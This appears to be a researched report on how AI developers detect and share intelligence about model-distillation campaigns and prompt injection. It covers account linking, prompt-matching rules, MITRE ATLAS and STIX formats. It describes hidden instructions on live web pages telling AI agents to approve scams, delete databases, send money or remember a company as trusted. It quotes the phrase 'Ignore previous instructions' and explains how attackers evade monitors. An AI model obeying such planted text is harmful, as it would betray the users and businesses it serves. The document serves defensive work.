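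Security researchers have found many such instructions on live websites. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained a hidden message, meant for any AI system reviewing the advertisement, that a compliance team had already approved it. Other pages contained instructions for agents to delete a database or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 published 16 web addresses and three payment links, and shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat information.

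Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an advertisement checker in real use. Its list of addresses includes both the scam and a harmless blog post about accessibility, whose author had hidden an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. A company that blocked every address on the list would block that post too. The payment links are probably the best indicators, because a scammer can copy a page to another domain in minutes but still needs somewhere to receive the money. The links are useful only until the payment company closes the account.

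Microsoft (2026) described a pattern of tampering with AI assistants instead of publishing a list of sites. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary, but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. The companies were real businesses seeking publicity, and some used a free tool made for the purpose. The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft says their success varied between assistants and over time.

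Microsoft told security teams to search for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". It also listed the matching MITRE ATLAS entries so that others could label the cases the same way. This pattern should stay useful longer than any single web address because it also catches sites that Microsoft never saw. But it could also flag an honest link that asks an assistant to cite its sources, and an advertiser can evade it by rewording the prompt.

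The security company Forcepoint used a similar method to find ten injections on live sites, searching for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", according to its *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Google's scans found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Searches for stock phrases work best against careless attackers and also turn up articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's report quotes so many malicious prompts that it opens with a notice asking AI agents not to follow them.

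## What defenders can observe and share

Attacks on frontier models leave many kinds of trace. For example, a stolen key may suddenly be used to send one-word messages, or hundreds of accounts may all ask for the same reasoning. A developer who wants to warn others has to decide which traces would be meaningful on another company's systems and how much each would reveal about honest customers.

Indicators fall into five types. Infrastructure indicators describe the machines and files an attacker uses. Account indicators come from registration, payment and the customer's device. Content indicators are pieces of text, such as a prompt template or a backdoor's trigger. Behavioural indicators are measurable patterns of use. Methods are the attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which each company can look for in its own way. There are few published measurements of how long indicators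 last, so the lifetimes in the table are rough estimates.

| Type | Example | Useful life | Privacy cost | Meaning to another provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Network address of a proxy's server | Hours to weeks for blocking, years for searching old logs | Low for a rented server, higher for a home connection | Good, if the proxy also buys from that provider |
| Infrastructure | Hash of a script that tests stolen keys | Until somebody edits the script | Almost none | Little, because model providers rarely see the file |
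| Account | Payment card used by 40 accounts | Weeks to months | High | Good, if both can compare cards safely |
| Account | Account number | Until the provider closes the account | Moderate | None |
| Content | Prompt template | Days for the exact words, months for the meaning | Low if the attacker wrote it, high if it contains a user's text | Good |
| Content | Backdoor trigger | Years | Almost none | Good, if both trained on the same text |
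| Behaviour | New accounts at maximum use from the first hour | Months | Low as a description, high as raw logs | Good, after adjusting for different usage limits |
| Behaviour | Half the traffic moves to a new model within a day | Months | Low | Fair, because keen customers do it too |
| Method | Asking for a "translation" of hidden reasoning | Until providers close the loophole | Almost none | Good, if its models also hide their reasoning |

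Domains can be very short-lived. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that some fraudsters are back in business the same day, and that a transfer station needs little more than a new domain and a message to its customers. Old network addresses can also mislead defenders. On 5 December, the FBI listed addresses from recent automated break-ins in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), but warned that cloud companies may since have reassigned them to harmless services. It advises companies to treat the list as a historical record and check each address before blocking it.

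Payment details stay useful longer, but sharing them exposes more private information. Companies sometimes hash them so that they can compare them without revealing them, but this protects card numbers poorly. The first six digits of a 16-digit card number identify the issuer, and the last is a check digit. Anyone who guesses the issuer has only a billion numbers to try, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not the other companies that hold the key.

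Descriptions of behaviour reveal much less about individuals, but they also fit many honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts with the throughput of a large enterprise. They also describe thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use", according to SecureWorld. A legal publisher using a model to summarise a million court judgments would also match that description. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes the same objection and advises companies to combine usage data with account, payment and network records.

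### Linking accounts

The February campaigns that Anthropic disclosed made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected the average account. A cap of 300 would have forced the attackers to open about 53,000 accounts, a little over twice as many, and would have locked out honest customers who write software all day. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, cites a later campaign that sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 each.

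Examining each account's queries separately doesn't help much either. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), Khilar simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, each about as active as a typical user. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time detected a campaign in at most 1 percent of weeks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) instead compares whole windows of traffic, which may mix many users' requests, with earlier windows of honest traffic. This can show that a campaign is under way, but the provider still has to find the accounts behind it.

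Defenders can look for accounts run by the same operator by drawing a graph. Each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that share an attribute, such as a payment card or a device. Suppose accounts A and B share a card, B and C share a device, and C and D share a network address. If nobody else uses that address, the four accounts probably have one operator. If the address belongs to a university with 4,000 customers, the graph links all of their accounts to the group as well.

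Rare attributes are therefore better evidence than common ones. A simple weight for an edge is log₁₀(N/n), where N is the provider's total number of accounts and n is the number that share the attribute. The following figures are invented and assume a provider with 10 million accounts.

| Shared attribute | Accounts that share it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 3 | 6.5 |
| Prompt template | 500 | 4.3 |
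| University network address | 4,000 | 3.4 |
| Email service | 4 million | 0.4 |

If an analyst links accounts only when the total weight reaches 5, a shared card is enough by itself and the university's address isn't. Two accounts that share both the address and the template score 7.7, so the analyst would link them. But adding the weights assumes that the attributes are unrelated, and students who copy prompts from the same worksheet share both for an innocent reason. Even a strong link can be wrong, because if a thief pays with a stolen card, the graph joins the thief's accounts to the card owner's.

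Careful attackers avoid creating such links. Moonshot used several types of account, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic may not see the payment card behind an account on a cloud platform, so it might have nothing to compare with an account opened directly with Anthropic.

The timing of requests can still give them away. An operator with many accounts needs a dispatcher, the code that chooses an account for each request. Khilar shows that dispatchers leave patterns in two times the provider can record, when a request arrives and when its answer finishes. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and whenever one goes quiet another soon starts. Khilar measures this turn-taking with a ratio:

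R = Var(X₁ + X₂ + … + X₄₀) / (Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(X₄₀))

Here Xᵢ is the number of requests account i has running at a given moment, and Var is the variance, which measures how much a number fluctuates. If 40 unrelated people each have one request running a fifth of the time, R is about 1, and the number of busy accounts mostly stays between 3 and 13. If the eight programs never pause, exactly eight accounts are busy at any moment, so the total has no variance and R is 0. Real programs pause between requests, so their R falls between 0 and 1.

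Khilar's method works best when the provider already knows some of a pool's accounts. Given a fifth of a pool, it ranked the rest within 20 minutes. For four kinds of pool, it ranked a pool account above a randomly chosen outsider 92 to 100 percent of the time. These tests involved at most 3,069 accounts. At 92 percent, an average of 8 percent of outsiders rank above a pool account. That is about 250 accounts in a test of that size but 800,000 for a provider with 10 million accounts, so a large provider would need to rule out most accounts first. Without any known accounts, a search of real traffic failed to find the rotating pools that Khilar had planted.

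Random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide a dispatcher that rotated through accounts, but giving each program its own account did. Where the provider's usage limits were tight, this cut the campaign's output to between 55 and 61 percent. Honest companies are a bigger problem for timing analysis, because a business that spreads its work over ten of its own keys produces the same pattern. Khilar concludes that timing can show that accounts share machinery but not why they share it.

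Defenders can also extend a partial list of accounts by comparing what the accounts ask about. Khilar started with 30 percent of a campaign's accounts and recovered 96 to 100 percent of them this way, although the test assumed that the provider knew how large the campaign was. Methods like these make even a short warning from another company useful. If OpenAI gave Anthropic a prompt template or a payment card that matched only a few Claude accounts, Anthropic could start from those and look for the rest.

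### Prompts as indicators

A proxy may use different cards and addresses at each provider, but someone copying several models who wants the same data from each will probably send them similar prompts. The security researcher Thomas Roccia calls such text an indicator of prompt compromise. Anvilogic's *Prompt compromise defense* quotes his definition, "patterns or artifacts within prompts" that suggest someone is exploiting, abusing or misusing a model.

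The simplest approach is to look for a malicious prompt's exact text, or its hash. A match on a long prompt is almost never a coincidence, but changing one comma prevents a match. dogesec, which makes threat intelligence software, argues that exact matching "collapses immediately" against people who reword their prompts. Filigran offers a connector that imports malicious prompts into a threat intelligence platform and creates an exact-match indicator for each. Exact matching can still catch people who copy prompts from one another, and programs that attach the same instruction to every request, as Alibaba's did.

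Near-duplicate hashing tolerates small changes. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of, say, three words and compares the runs from two texts. The instruction "explain your reasoning step by step before giving the final answer" contains nine such runs. If a copyist replaces "giving" with "writing", six survive. The two versions have 12 different runs between them and share six, so their similarity is 50 percent. In a 300-word prompt, the same change would leave the similarity at about 98 percent. Software can estimate this similarity from short lists of hashes, so companies can compare prompts without exchanging the text, although anyone who guesses a prompt can check the guess. Paraphrasing defeats the method. For example, "Show all your working, then state your conclusion" means much the same as the original instruction but shares no three-word run with it.

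Defenders can use embeddings to detect paraphrased questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two companies can compare these lists only if they use the same embedding model. People trying to copy a model can try to avoid detection by surrounding each question with unrelated text or by mixing their questions with ordinary ones. The method also flags honest people who ask about the same subject, so the provider has to set a similarity threshold that balances false alarms against missed copying.

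Khilar measured how well embeddings work when a monitor compares groups of accounts, using real chatbot conversations with simulated campaigns added. In 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns, which sent questions from a public dataset, in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. When every campaign account also sent ordinary prompts, the best version still caught the campaign in 50 to 96 percent of weeks. No version caught a campaign that used only real users' prompts, selected to cover useful topics more often than usual.

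The conditions favoured detection, because campaign accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in each comparison. When their share was 2.5 percent or less, none of the monitors combined a low false alarm rate with a good chance of catching the campaign. An operator could also defeat the monitor by starting slowly, because the monitor's baseline for normal activity came from earlier weeks. However, the campaigns that escaped every monitor improved a small student model by at most 42 percent as much as the most detectable campaign did.

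Honest customers also coordinate, which limits how well any such monitor can work. Khilar gives the example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems. When honest groups ran a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts, one version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as it did for a distillation campaign. If an honest group whose questions look exactly like a campaign's appears in one week out of ten, a monitor that catches the campaign half the time must also flag that group half the time, which alone causes false alarms in 5 percent of weeks. A provider that tolerates false alarms in only 1 percent of weeks can then catch the campaign at most 10 percent of the time. This is a particular problem when a copyist forwards its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, because those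 requests come from real users.

Roccia's rule language, NOVA, combines several of these techniques. Its rules resemble those of YARA, which analysts use to describe malicious files. A rule can contain keywords, a sentence that the prompt should resemble in meaning, and a question for a language model to answer about the prompt. A final condition specifies which of these must match. The project's public page, Nova Hunting, links to a collection of shared rules and to PromptIntel, a catalogue of malicious prompts.

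dogesec reproduces a PromptIntel entry for a prompt that asks for code to receive commands over a network and run them. The prompt must contain the word "socket", at least one of "receive_command", "subprocess" and "connection", and either "execute" or "send". It must also either resemble a description of such a program or lead the language model to answer that it requests one. dogesec writes that NOVA rules still fire when attackers reword a prompt, but this one often wouldn't. A request for a program that "listens on a network port and runs whatever it receives" doesn't contain "socket", so the rule fails whatever the language model thinks.

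Removing the keywords would close that gap but make the rule slower and less precise, since the software would have to compute an embedding or consult a language model for every prompt. A prompt can also include text meant to stop the language model from flagging it. The same method could cover distillation, for instance with a rule that checks whether a prompt is meant to obtain a model's hidden reasoning. dogesec's article gives no error rates for any rule, and NOVA's package page warns of bugs and incomplete features.

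### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the accounts it looks for are rare. For example, a provider might have 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which is Anthropic's count for the February campaigns, and 9,976,000 honest ones. All figures in this example except the 24,000 are invented. If the provider's detector catches 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones, it flags 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones, so only about 18 percent of its flags are correct.

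The provider can check its flags against another provider's detector. Suppose this second detector would catch 60 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flag 5 percent of the honest ones. Both rates are worse than the first detector's, but flagging only the accounts that both detectors flag raises the share of correct flags to about 72 percent. It also lowers the share of fraud caught from 90 percent to 54 percent, because the second detector catches only 60 percent of the fraud that the first one catches.

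| An account is flagged if | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector flags it | 21,600 | 99,760 | 18% | 90% |
| Both flag it, with independent errors | 12,960 | 4,988 | 72% | 54% |
| Both flag it, but half of the first detector's false alarms recur | 12,960 | 49,880 | 21% | 54% |
| Either flags it, with independent errors | 23,040 | 593,572 | 4% | 96% |

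The 72 percent figure assumes that the detectors err independently, so that the second is no more likely to flag an honest account that the first flagged than any other honest account. That is doubtful, because a company that tests models in bulk looks odd to every provider it uses. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 21 percent of the joint flags are right. The provider then loses two-fifths of its correct detections and gains almost nothing. The figure also assumes independence for fraudulent accounts. Both detectors could flag anywhere from 50 to 60 percent of these, depending on how much their detections overlap.

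Sharing can itself destroy the independence of two providers' evidence. If the first provider shares its list of flagged accounts and the second adds them to its own watchlist, the second's later "confirmation" contains no new evidence. Providers can avoid this by recording where each flag came from and counting only signals that the other provider observed for itself.

The two providers must also establish that they are looking at the same customer. A false account at Anthropic may have no counterpart at OpenAI, and if it does, the two accounts may share only a card or a phone number. In the example, sending the first detector's full list for comparison would disclose details of almost 100,000 honest people and businesses. The provider could send only its most suspicious cases, but this would miss some fraud.

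Reducing false alarms at the first provider can do almost as much as a second opinion. If the first detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of honest accounts instead of 1 percent, about 68 percent of its flags would be right, and it would still catch 90 percent of the fraud. 许 reports that the classifier Anthropic uses to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. That rate appears to be per request, though, so an honest account's chance of being flagged grows with each request it sends. At exactly 0.1 percent, with errors spread evenly, about half of honest accounts that sent 670 requests would be flagged at least once, and a provider that closed accounts after a single flag would lose many honest customers.

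## Describing attacks in a common format

Companies that warn each other about attacks need to know when they have seen the same thing, which is difficult if each uses its own terms. For resold access to models, the US agencies write about transfer stations, Anthropic about hydra clusters and Google about LLM Mixers. These terms overlap but differ slightly in meaning. An analyst who searches old reports for one name will miss the others, or may count one network three times. Nobody can add up the figures either, because Anthropic counts exchanges, Google counted prompts and the agencies give billions of tokens.

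Catalogues of attack methods help defenders name methods consistently by giving each one a number that anyone can cite. Data formats provide a standard way to record the details of a particular attack, so software can find the date or network address without a person reading the report.

### The ATLAS catalogue

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer networks. MITRE ATLAS is the equivalent for attacks on AI systems. MITRE says that it created ATLAS with Microsoft in 2020 and that the project got its present name in 2021, when Cardiff University, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined.

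ATLAS groups attackers' techniques under the tactics they serve and divides many techniques into sub-techniques. Its case studies break an attack or a demonstration into steps and list a technique for each. One covers an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million, according to MITRE (2023).

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in for the target model. Many techniques also have an ATT&CK equivalent. For example, using stolen passwords and keys is AML.T0012 in ATLAS and T1078 in ATT&CK, so a security team that already searches its records by ATT&CK number can include these cases in its searches.

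ATLAS grew from 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021) to 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), and to 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques by August 2026 (Expel, *What is MITRE ATLAS?*). Many of the additions concern AI agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, has made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques, and has produced its first "Rapid Response Report" on a new incident. In 2024, MITRE also launched a scheme for sharing AI incidents. Companies submit accounts of attacks, and MITRE passes anonymised versions to other contributors.

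Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help. Five are banks, and only one, Microsoft, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The list does not include Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, the developers who have published the most about distillation. Their absence may help explain why ATLAS covers the subject rather thinly.

These entries cover the main attacks on frontier models:

| Attack | ATLAS entry | Maturity |
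|---|---|---|
| Using a model through its API | AML.T0040, AI Model Inference API Access | Realized |
| Buying access from a reseller | AML.T0008.005, AI Service Proxies | Realized |
| Training a copy on a model's answers | AML.T0024.002, Extract AI Model | Realized |
| Poisoning training data | AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
| Tampering with a package such as LiteLLM | AML.T0010.001, AI Software, under AI Supply Chain Compromise | Realized |
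| Hiding instructions in a web page | AML.T0051.001, Indirect, under LLM Prompt Injection | Demonstrated |

The last column shows how strong the evidence is. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones in a realistic exercise, and "realized" ones in a real attack. MITRE's grade for hidden instructions looks cautious, since security companies keep finding such instructions on live websites. However, these findings don't show that any model obeyed the instructions.

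### Same attack, different labels

Two companies can use ATLAS and still label the same attack differently. Its entries for Extract AI Model and Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) both describe, in almost the same words, someone who queries a model repeatedly, collects the answers and trains another model on them. In the first entry the attacker wants the model's value, while in the second they want a copy to practice on before attacking the original. A developer watching the requests arrive usually can't tell which purpose the attacker has.

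Some labels are wrong. The security company Security Arsenal matched the distillation campaigns to three ATLAS techniques, including AML.T0044, Full AI Model Access. MITRE reserves that technique for attackers who have complete knowledge of a model's design and parameters, which someone copying a model through its answers lacks. Security Arsenal also used older names for all three techniques, with "ML" where MITRE now writes "AI". The technique numbers stayed the same, so they are safer to cite than the names.

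There are also competing catalogues. On 13 October 2026 MITRE added AI techniques to ATT&CK itself (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), including prompt injection and the theft of information through AI agents (三村, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, 2026). An analyst can now file a prompt injection under either catalogue. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has a separate index for attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

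Several catalogues can coexist if somebody maintains the mappings between them, as MITRE does for many ATLAS entries. Such mapping can make findings useful to other organizations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses ATT&CK techniques to classify a year of cases in which attackers used AI. Verizon then included some of these Anthropic results in its annual report on data breaches.

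### How the agencies mapped distillation

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI matched much of the behaviour they describe to ATLAS. SecureWorld takes this as a sign that the US government wants companies to treat distillation as hostile activity rather than a business dispute. The agencies also refer readers to NIST's guidance (Edwards, 2026, *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*).

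Most of the mapped behaviours SecureWorld describes have a clear counterpart in the July release. Transfer stations match AI Service Proxies, and requests from false accounts match AI Model Inference API Access. Coaxing a model into writing its hidden reasoning fits LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), which covers attempts to get any output a model is supposed to withhold. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours is harder to place because it is more a clue about how the company was organised than a technique.

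The agencies also listed four methods that they said ATLAS lacked.

| Missing method | What the companies allegedly did | A related ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evading regional and subscription limits | Bought premium subscriptions in bulk and spread sessions over a pool of accounts | AI Service Proxies |
| Central request routing | Controlled access to many models and providers through one system | AI Service Proxies |
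| Automatic metadata removal | Stripped details about the user from every request | Defense Evasion, a tactic |
| Systematic cost optimisation | Chose the route for each request partly by price | Cost Harvesting, which is nearly the opposite |

MITRE had partly filled the first two gaps before the agencies wrote about them. In March 2026 it added an entry to ATLAS called AI Service Proxies, which cites Anthropic's February disclosure and mentions traffic spread over different accounts and cloud platforms. But the entry is about buying from a commercial reseller, while StepFun allegedly ran its own pool of employee accounts, which leaves different traces. The entry is also of limited help to defenders, since PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS, shows no mitigation for it.

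Metadata removal is probably the clearest gap. MITRE defines Defense Evasion as an attempt to avoid detection by "AI-enabled security software", but a company that strips its name from requests is avoiding much more ordinary checks.

Cost optimisation may not belong in the catalogue, because ordinary customers also look for the cheapest way to buy the same answers, and MITRE's Cost Harvesting entry is about attackers who run up someone else's bill. It could still be a useful clue, because if hundreds of accounts move from one cloud platform to another on the day a price changes, one piece of software may be controlling them all.

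The July release came out more than a month before the advisory, so it couldn't reflect the list. MITRE publishes updates monthly and may have added some of the four methods since.

### STIX, TAXII and MISP

An ATLAS number identifies a method, but not who used it, when, or from which address. Companies can record those details in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format maintained by the standards body OASIS. A STIX report is a set of objects written in JSON, a text format that people and programs can both read. Each object has a type, an identifier and a fixed list of fields. The types include threat actors, campaigns, attack patterns (STIX's term for techniques) and indicators. Relationship objects link other objects, for example to record that a campaign uses a certain attack pattern.

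MITRE also publishes ATLAS in STIX format on GitHub, so threat intelligence software can load the whole catalogue and link a report to the right entry. For example, the documentation for ThreatQ, one such product, shows the tactic Reconnaissance as an object with the ATLAS number AML.TA0002. The object's type is "x-mitre-tactic", which MITRE had to create because STIX has no type for tactics.

TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for sending STIX objects between organisations. A server holds one or more collections of objects, and each member's software uses an encrypted web connection to request everything added since it last connected. Members with permission can add their own objects. The operator can give each collection its own access list, so an industry group could run one collection for its members and another that governments can also read.

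MISP is a free, open-source platform for storing and exchanging threat information. It has its own format but can import and export STIX. A 2024 file credited to MITRE puts the ATLAS techniques into MISP's format so users can attach them to reports as labels.

### A distillation campaign in STIX

Suppose a developer called Larkfield notices that 412 accounts are sending its Heron 2 model the same request for coding answers with full reasoning. Many of the requests come from one server. Larkfield doesn't know who is responsible, so its analyst calls the operator LF-07 and writes the following objects.

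| Object | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | Larkfield, the company making the report |
| Threat actor | LF-07, an unidentified operator |
| Campaign | "Slate", first seen 3 November 2026, last seen 17 November, aimed at coding answers with reasoning |
| Attack pattern | Extract AI Model, AML.T0024.002 |
| Attack pattern | AI Service Proxies, AML.T0008.005 |
| Indicator | Requests from the address 203.0.113.40 |
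| Indicator | The prompt template |
| Five relationships | Slate is attributed to LF-07; Slate uses each attack pattern; each indicator indicates Slate |

The first indicator looks like this in STIX:

```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--4f1c2a9e-7b3d-4c55-9e0a-2d6b8f7a1c30",
  "created": "2026-11-17T15:20:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-17T15:20:00.000Z",
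  "name": "Server used by LF-07",
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.40']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-17T00:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 80,
  "object_marking_refs": [
    "marking-definition--f88d31f6-486f-44da-b317-01333bde0b82"
  ]
}
```

The "pattern" line is the test that another company's software will run. The analyst sets the indicator to expire after two weeks and rates the company's confidence at 80 out of 100. The long code near the end is STIX's standard identifier for TLP:AMBER, a Traffic Light Protocol label that lets recipients share the object within their own organisation and with clients who need it. The agencies marked their September advisory TLP:CLEAR, which lets anyone pass it on. Two days later, WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) Joint Advisory* (2026) relayed it to water companies.

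Larkfield uploads the objects to a TAXII server. An hour later, software at Brackwater, a second fictional developer, downloads them and searches the company's logs for the address. It finds matching requests and sends back a sighting, an object that records when and how often Brackwater saw the indicator. Larkfield now knows that the operator is using at least one other provider, and neither company has had to reveal a customer's name.

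The companies may still not notice that they have been investigating the same campaign. STIX normally calculates an address's identifier from the address itself, so Larkfield and Brackwater get the same identifier for 203.0.113.40 without consulting each other. Campaign identifiers are random, so if Brackwater had already recorded the campaign under another name, software would show two campaigns until an analyst compared them and marked one as a duplicate.

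### What fits badly

The address was easy to record. The prompt template is a better clue, but standard STIX has no object for a prompt. The analyst could store the template as a file or paste it into a note. Brackwater's staff could then read it, but their software wouldn't automatically compare it with incoming requests.

STIX allows an indicator to contain a rule in another language, so Larkfield could send a NOVA rule that matches the template's wording or meaning, but Brackwater would need software that runs NOVA. If the rule used a language model, the two companies might also get different results from it.

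Patterns of use across many accounts are harder to express. STIX's own pattern language can require an event to happen, say, five times within half an hour, but it can't require 400 different accounts to send similar text. Sigma, a common rule format for searching logs, can count different accounts, and a STIX indicator can contain a Sigma rule. But the rule has to name the fields in the log, and AI providers don't all record the same ones. An account may be a person at one provider and a company with a thousand employees at another. Larkfield would probably have to describe the pattern in a sentence and leave Brackwater's analysts to write their own search.

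STIX also lacks a standard way to record that a campaign targets a model, though it has one for organisations, places and vulnerabilities. The analyst can create a software object named "Heron" with the version "2" and link it to the campaign with a general "related to" relationship, but the same link could mean that LF-07 used Heron to write its tools. The version number can also mislead, because a developer can change a hosted model's system instructions or safeguards without renaming it. A trick that worked on Heron 2 one day may fail the next.

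Companies can fix such problems by agreeing on an extension, a published definition that adds fields or whole objects to STIX. OASIS did this for the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels changed in 2022, a year after the current version of STIX came out. An extension for AI threats might add a prompt object, and a model object with fields for the developer, version and date of use. In MISP, any user can define a new object type with a short template. Writing these definitions is easier than getting every recipient to use them. Software that doesn't recognise an extension will usually ignore it, so a company might receive the prompt template and never check for it.

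### Why CVE numbers seldom help

Software companies already have a successful system of shared names for security flaws. A CVE number identifies one flaw in a particular product, and its record usually lists the affected versions. An administrator can look up the number, see that version 3.1 has the flaw and 3.2 doesn't, and install 3.2.

Distillation relies on the model answering questions, which is the service customers pay for, so there is no vulnerability for a CVE to identify. Security Arsenal notes that no CVE applies to the campaigns because the companies used the API as its makers intended.

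Jailbreaks are closer to flaws, but they rarely have clear boundaries. The same wording may work on only some models, succeed in one attempt out of five, and stop working after an unannounced update. Customers of a hosted model have no patch to install. MITRE points out that many systems rely on the same few models through an API and therefore share their weaknesses, so the list of products affected by one jailbreak could include thousands of applications whose makers have never heard of it.

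CVE numbers still work when an AI product has a specific flaw that its maker can fix. CVE-2025-32711, for example, identifies a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let instructions hidden in an email extract a user's data. Microsoft could fix that flaw even though the underlying model, like every other, remained vulnerable to prompt injection.

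## Who exchanges the information, and by what rules

Before a developer sends a competitor evidence about its own customers, it needs to know who will read it and what they may do with it. Six companies have agreed on these rules by contract through the Frontier Model Forum. They can also exchange warnings privately and with governments, mostly on terms that aren't public.

### The Frontier Model Forum

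Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to create secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum at first helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what else the companies could share. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement covering vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. In May 2026 the Forum's six members were still the only participants.

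The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which recipients may use what they receive.

| Permitted use | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improving detection and profiling attackers |
| Safe development of models | Training a model on artificial examples that address a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Preparing countermeasures to particular threats in advance |
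| Model evaluations | Building safety tests and staging attacks on models |
| Safeguards | Improving defences against known attacks, such as poisoned data |
| Safety research | Studying safety and supporting independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Writing internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spotting odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
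| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems |

Several of these overlap, and the list mainly rules out commercial use. If Anthropic shares a jailbreak, OpenAI can generate similar prompts and train its own model to refuse them, but it can't use the warning to win over Anthropic's customers.

The list mostly covers work a company does on its own models, systems and policies. It doesn't include passing warnings on to others, such as telling a payment company about a batch of stolen cards. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run cloud platforms that sell other developers' models, and the staff who run those platforms may most need to hear about a reseller proxy. The full agreement may cover such warnings, but the Forum has not published it.

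In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared all three kinds of information. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, none of which concerns a particular attacker. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning a biological attack or cyberattack.

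Clearer evidence that members exchange information about attackers came two months later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect adversarial distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that, by Bloomberg's account, this sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

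In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI still listed "cross-organization intelligence sharing" among three things American AI companies should do immediately. They wanted model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare what they see. The agencies may have thought the Forum's exchange was too narrow, since its six participants do not include specialist aggregators like those the Chinese developers used.

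The Forum says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it hasn't published how many warnings members exchange or how quickly they arrive. Speed matters because a proxy's address may be useless for blocking within hours. Some participants in ordinary cybersecurity exchanges are more open about volume. *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) reports that the security company Trinity Cyber sends the Cyber Threat Alliance several thousand indicators a week and sees research before its public release. Volume is a poor measure of value, since one working jailbreak could be more useful than a thousand expired domains, but without any figures outsiders can't tell whether members use the Forum's exchange often or hardly at all.

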